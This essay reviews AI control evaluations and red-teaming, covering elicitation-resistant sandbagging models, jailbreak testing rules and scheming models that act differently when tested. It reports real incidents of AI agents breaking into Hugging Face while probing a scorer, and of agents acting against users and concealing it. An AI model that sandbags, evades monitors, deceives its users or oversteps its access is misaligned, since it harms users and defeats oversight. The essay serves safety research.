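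*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows that damage in a model that knows more than the people or systems supervising it. The researchers gave models short pieces of code and asked them to find a security flaw. They used 250 easy cases, which a weaker model could also solve, and 250 hard ones, which it usually couldn't. They then trained the stronger model to report the easy flaws and withhold the hard ones. The table shows how often three versions of the stronger model reported hard flaws in the held-out test cases.

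| What the testers did | Original model | Password-locked model | Model trained to resist elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Had the weaker model press it for ten turns | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained it briefly on unrelated conversations | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Trained it very briefly on the weaker model's answers | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

The resistant model hadn't lost the knowledge, since the hard flaws still appeared in its private reasoning about as often as in the original model's, but prompting recovered none of it. The first column also shows that training can do damage. Training on the weaker model's answers brought out most of the password-locked model's hidden ability, but it cut the original model's performance by two-thirds. A red team that saw only the score after training might mistake the damage for the model's natural limit.

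The model stopped withholding after eight times as much training on unrelated conversations, and then reported 40% of the hard flaws. Finke and colleagues had also given it knowledge of the methods they would use against it, and they say stronger methods may succeed. They deliberately made it a difficult practice target, so its resistance is weak evidence of how strongly a naturally arising sandbagger would resist.

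Control red teams may face this gap in skill more often in future. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI systems surpassing human ability, and expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens. If the model is better at an attack than anyone on the team, the team's demonstrations are like those Llama 7B provided for the password-locked models. They may teach the model to attack somewhat better than the team can, while leaving much of its ability unused.

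People can recognise a successful attack even if they couldn't have designed it, which makes it attractive to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The team's demonstrations can get the model to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. In the password-lock experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues found that mediocre demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

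A capable but unwilling model might improve for a while and then stop short of its best. Jang and colleagues describe this possibility in their account of exploration hacking. On a graph of the model's progress, it could look like an ordinary plateau. The team can only conclude that the model is able to attack at least as well as it did in its best recorded performance. Repeating the evaluation with better demonstrations and more training would show whether performance is still rising. If it is, the developer should expect the real adversary to be stronger than the one its safeguards have beaten.

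## What the red team may know and do

Organisers who doubt that their red team is as skilled as a real attacker can compensate by explaining the safeguards to it, letting it practise, or allowing it more tools and time than the attacker would have. Each is a conservative assumption, one that favours the attacker so that the test overstates the risk rather than understating it. The developer has more reason to trust a defence that holds under these conditions, but after a failure still has to work out whether the defence was weak or the organisers were too generous.

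### At least as much as the novice has

In jailbreak red-teaming, the organisers can base what the red team may know and do on the person it represents. Clymer and colleagues, whose hypothetical developer worries about novices, require the red team to have at least the affordances a novice would have. If a novice could use the internet, other AI models, paid online workers or a cash budget, the red team can too. The same applies to information, so a developer that plans to publish a description of its safeguards when it releases the assistant should show the red team that description during the test. Otherwise real attackers will have information that the testers lacked.

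Red-teamers may also look through all the requests and start with whichever seem easiest. A novice working on a real project couldn't do this, because the later steps are useless without the early ones. Suppose the safeguards block only one essential step. A red-teamer with 100 requests might get 99 answered, and the developer would record that the safeguards had failed almost completely, even though a novice would be stuck.

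Clymer and colleagues suggest ways to make this assumption less conservative. The developer could sort the requests into stages and hand them out in a plausible sequence, with different red-teamers starting at different points so that together they test every part. This requires more work from the experts who study how an attack would unfold. Handing out requests in a random order would take less work but might give a wrong estimate of how hard the real sequence is. Alternatively, the red-teamers could keep choosing freely but be scored on the stage where they did worst, which would encourage them to cover every stage.

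Some rules must correct for advantages that the test accidentally gives the red team. The developer in the example updates its safeguards every 24 hours, so a red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set before the next update. A novice couldn't use that many answers in a day, and experts in the example put the limit at three. During the test, the safeguards therefore update after every three successful requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. The tested system reacts faster than the real one only when the red team gets answers faster than a novice could use them.

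Unlike a real attacker, the red team also has to obey the law, and more money or information can't remove that disadvantage. When the developer measures how hard it is to regain access after a ban, it therefore asks experts to estimate how much illegal methods would help and adjusts the result.

### How much to tell the red team about the answers

It is harder to decide how much a red-teamer should know about the information they are trying to get. A jailbroken model can give wrong answers, and a novice may not be able to tell. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle this.

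The most realistic option is to keep the correct answers from the red-teamers and penalise them heavily for each wrong submission, since a novice who followed wrong instructions would lose time in much the same way. The drawback is that the red-teamers must not know the answers already, which is difficult to arrange. A developer that tests continuously will eventually give people questions they have answered before. It may also replace dangerous questions with harmless ones to avoid spreading dangerous information, and red-teamers may be able to look up the answers to those.

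The hypothetical developer chooses a more conservative option, which Anthropic used in one of its bounty programmes. The red-teamers still don't receive the answers, but they can submit up to once every five minutes without a penalty, and they learn their score each time. The same leaks can occur, and the feedback is help a novice wouldn't have.

An example shows how much that feedback can matter. Suppose a jailbroken model answers each of ten questions correctly half the time, and that asking again gives an independent result. A novice who accepts the first answer to every question gets all ten right with probability 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. A red-teamer who resubmits each answer until the grader accepts it needs 20 submissions on average, which takes about 100 minutes at one every five minutes. The developer would then record full success for a jailbreak that would almost always give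 a novice at least one wrong answer. A real novice could catch some mistakes by trying the answers out, so the true threat lies between these two cases.

The most conservative option is to give the red-teamers the correct answers at the start, so they can see where the model has gone wrong and press it on that point. Organisers have to disqualify anyone who just gives the model the answer and gets it to repeat it. This is the least realistic of the three arrangements, but red-teamers can't spoil it by knowing the answers beforehand, so a developer can reuse the same questions indefinitely.

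Clymer and colleagues think any of the three can be part of a valid safety case. A developer that wants to compare its safeguards from one year to the next might reasonably accept the extra pessimism for a test it can keep reusing. If it wants to estimate the harm novices would actually do, the first option is better, provided it can keep finding red-teamers who don't know the answers.

### What a deployed model would know

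A control evaluation has no novice for the red team to copy. Its designers can instead justify what they give the red team by asking what a scheming model could find out if it were used as the developer intends.

The model would probably know something about its safeguards. Its training data may include published research on the subject, and it may come across more in the documents and code it works with. Open Philanthropy raises the possibility of making a model forget how AI companies monitor their systems, but adds that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove information from models. Organisers who keep the red team ignorant of the safeguards are therefore assuming that the developer can keep them secret from the model, which it may not be able to do.

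How much memory the red team should have depends more on the product. A model that starts every session afresh can't build on what it discovered earlier, while one that keeps notes or shares files with other copies might. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) warn that scheming systems could learn about their safeguards and adapt to them over time. They advise developers to keep the details secret and to stop models from accumulating such knowledge or passing it between copies. If the organisers give the red team no memory between tasks, the developer has to keep the real model without memory too. A later version with memory would need a new test.

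The most important of these questions is whether the model could practise, because practice can turn a mediocre attacker into a strong one. Balesni and colleagues expect that a model usually couldn't, since its failed attempts would probably give it away. They add that in some arrangements a failure could go unnoticed for a long time, so the designers need to check whether that could happen in the one they are testing.

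Suppose, again with invented figures, that each plan a red team thinks of has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and that a rehearsal shows whether a plan works. A model that can't rehearse has to commit to one plan, and succeeds 10% of the time if it is no better than the team. A team that can rehearse 20 different plans finds at least one that works with probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or about 88%.

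Practice lets this team do as well as a much more capable model that would choose a working plan 88% of the time without rehearsal, which is a good reason to allow practice. But if the real model is no more capable than the team, the test overstates the model's chance of success almost ninefold. The calculation also assumes that the team can think of a plan that works. If only a stronger attacker could, the team will fail every rehearsal, no matter how many it gets.

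Balesni and colleagues list several reasons why a human red team might currently be better than a model at getting past safeguards. The team can practise, study the company's security procedures, use a search engine when the model can't, and get help from weaker AI systems that the developer trusts. Organisers may deliberately give the red team more than the model would have, because the extra knowledge may make up for the team not being clever enough.

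The red team can also decide how much of its knowledge to share with the untrusted model. Open Philanthropy suggests running control evaluations with fewer hints for the model. If the model succeeds on 40% of tasks with a detailed plan from the team but on only 5% when it knows just the goal, most of the measured danger comes from the team's planning. The developer would then want to know how soon a model might come up with such a plan by itself. Running the evaluation both ways takes more work, but it separates the model's ability to carry out a plan from its ability to come up with one. A developer could repeat the version with fewer hints on each new model to see how quickly the gap is closing.

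### When generosity rejects a usable system

Conservative assumptions are easy to defend one at a time, but their effects multiply. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year and the developer is willing to accept 4%. If the organisers make three assumptions that each double the estimate, it rises to 8%, and the developer rejects a system with a quarter of the risk it would have accepted.

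Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative tests amount to "crying wolf" and needlessly burden companies. They see developing reliable tests that depend less on pessimism as an important area for future work. In a control evaluation, the burden is mostly lost work. The blue team may have to block more of what the model produces, or have people check more of it, until the model is no longer worth using. A test that every arrangement fails also doesn't help the developer choose among them.

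A developer can avoid some of this by changing the rules in stages. It could begin with a very well-informed red team that can practise freely. If the safeguards hold, nobody needs to argue about what a real model would know. If they fail, the organisers can remove the least plausible advantage and repeat the test, as long as they have evidence that a deployed model wouldn't have that advantage. They should decide in advance what would count as evidence, because a developer that is eager to release a model will find it easy to call each successful attack unrealistic.

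Balesni and colleagues would give such disputes to a judge. Under their scheme, the red team names a safety property that it expects the model could violate, then proposes a test and an attack. The blue team can object that the proposal is unfair. The judge decides whether the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, whether the test is a good way to check for it, and whether the attack is fair. The red team runs the test only after these decisions. If the safeguards fail, the blue team has to improve them before another round begins. The developer can deploy the model once the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept, though the red team can make new ones later.

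They also suggest limiting what the blue team learns about successful attacks, so that it looks for defences that would work against other attacks too. As of 2024, nobody had tested the whole process extensively. Much would depend on the judge, who has to rule on what a scheming model could know and do. It would help if the judge didn't work for the developer, but an outsider may know less about how the company uses its models.

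### Which way the errors run

When the red team stands in for novices, too much skill is usually an error on the safe side. If the red-teamers are far better than any novice, the developer will underestimate how long the safeguards would delay novices, and may spend money on protection it doesn't need. The main exception is a novice who obtains an expert's method.

A human team that plays a model more capable than itself makes the opposite error, because the model may find an attack that the team couldn't. Balesni and colleagues say that a control evaluation is strong evidence only if the red team is better than the model at getting past the safeguards. They know of no reliable way to show that a red team is better, and they doubt that any could be if the model is sufficiently capable.

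A control evaluation can therefore overestimate what the model knows and underestimate how well it would use that knowledge. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. As models improve, the red team's extra affordances will make up for less of the gap in ability, so rules that were conservative for one model may not be conservative for its successor.

A test inside a real company has the same uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. He had to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, the company's AI model, and work out how to start a "rogue deployment" without getting caught. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. A person in that role may learn things about the company that a model wouldn't, but can't work at a model's speed or run as several copies.

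METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, used findings from this exercise and tests of the models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The report separates the agents' means (what harm they were capable of), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

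This separation is useful because a person playing the model can show that an opportunity exists even if that person isn't a good measure of the model's means. If the person finds a gap that the model can't yet use, the developer has time to close it. However, the evidence behind METR's conclusion is hard for outsiders to check, because METR allowed the companies to redact non-public information and to withdraw without explanation.

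### Behaviour in the test and behaviour in use

Letting the red team know and do more can't help if the model behaves differently during the test. Both exercises assume it won't, but a scheming model has a reason to.

Clymer and colleagues argue that the models of the time were not good enough at faking, and they give several other reasons for accepting the assumption in their misuse safety case. They see little reason why misalignment that rarely appears would do so just when somebody is trying to jailbreak the model for help with a pathogen. They know of nobody who might have poisoned the training data to help novices make pathogens. And helping novices probably wouldn't serve a misaligned model's goals.

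Most of these arguments depend on the particular danger and would need rethinking for a different one. The claim about what models could do in early 2025 is going out of date, since models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model recognised the red-teamers and became more careful, the developer would credit its safeguards for resistance that could disappear after release. Adding red-teamers or paying them more wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be attacking the same careful model.

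Control evaluations avoid much of this difficulty because the red team decides how the untrusted model behaves. The problem remains wherever the result depends on something the red team doesn't control. A scheming model might sandbag when the red team tries to make it attack well. The blue team may also use other models to check the untrusted model's work, and if one of those is scheming too, it could be more reliable during the evaluation than afterwards. This is a strong reason to require designers to justify which models they trust.

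People can also behave differently in a test. Balesni and colleagues point out that human reviewers may become less vigilant when the work is routine or nothing has gone wrong for a long time. A blue team that has just started a two-day exercise and knows an attack is coming will probably be more alert than the same people six months into ordinary use. Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks to keep reviewers attentive and help the developer check whether its safeguards have deteriorated.

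Balesni and colleagues explain that a scheming model may pass a test that stages an opportunity to misbehave, even if it can't tell that the opportunity is staged. It might believe the opportunity is real and still decide that it isn't worth the risk, or it might act on only a very small share of its opportunities. If it misbehaved once in 10,000 chances, a test with 1,000 staged chances would find nothing about 90% of the time. Over 100,000 real chances, it would misbehave about ten times.

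Balesni and colleagues think a developer could rule out faking only by watching for signs of it in the model's written reasoning or internal activity. Written reasoning helps only if the model can't disguise its intentions or think without writing it down. Methods for reading internal activity were mostly unvalidated when they wrote in 2024, and they concluded that the conditions for relying on this kind of test had not been met. They would use such evidence only to support a safety case that rests mainly on control or on the model's inability to do harm.

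### Real misbehaviour and the assumed adversary

The red team in a control evaluation usually plays a patient adversary that has a hidden goal and misbehaves when it expects to get away with it. In some of the clearest recent cases of misbehaviour, the AI had a narrower aim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

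An agent that wants a better score may have no plans beyond its current task. If so, the threat of a later shutdown may not deter it much, and it may take risks that a patient schemer would avoid. Its attempts could be easier to catch but also much more frequent. It may also cause harm through the way it pursues its ordinary task, and a red team that tests only a separate side task could miss that harm. Organisers could add a round in which the red team plays an agent that cares only about its score.

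Other cases are closer to the usual assumption. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some tried to hide what they had done. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to deceive real people. The institute said it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly "without specific prompting". So at least some of the deception that a red team instructs a model to carry out can also appear without those instructions.

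These cases don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Transformer notes that the hacking incidents it discusses all happened during tests of cyber skills, on models without the safeguards that limit those skills in the public versions. But people took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour in each case, and sometimes weeks or months. Ending an evaluation at the first suspicious act would simulate a much faster response than these developers and testers achieved.

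METR's 44 incidents also include only those that people noticed. A scheming model that hid successfully would be missing, so the record is poor evidence that patient adversaries don't exist, though it is better evidence that impatient ones do. Organisers have good reason to test against both. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, to find out what motives led to the behaviour and where those motives came from. With that access, investigators could also establish what the agents knew about their safeguards, which would give organisers some real cases to compare with the affordances they give their red teams.
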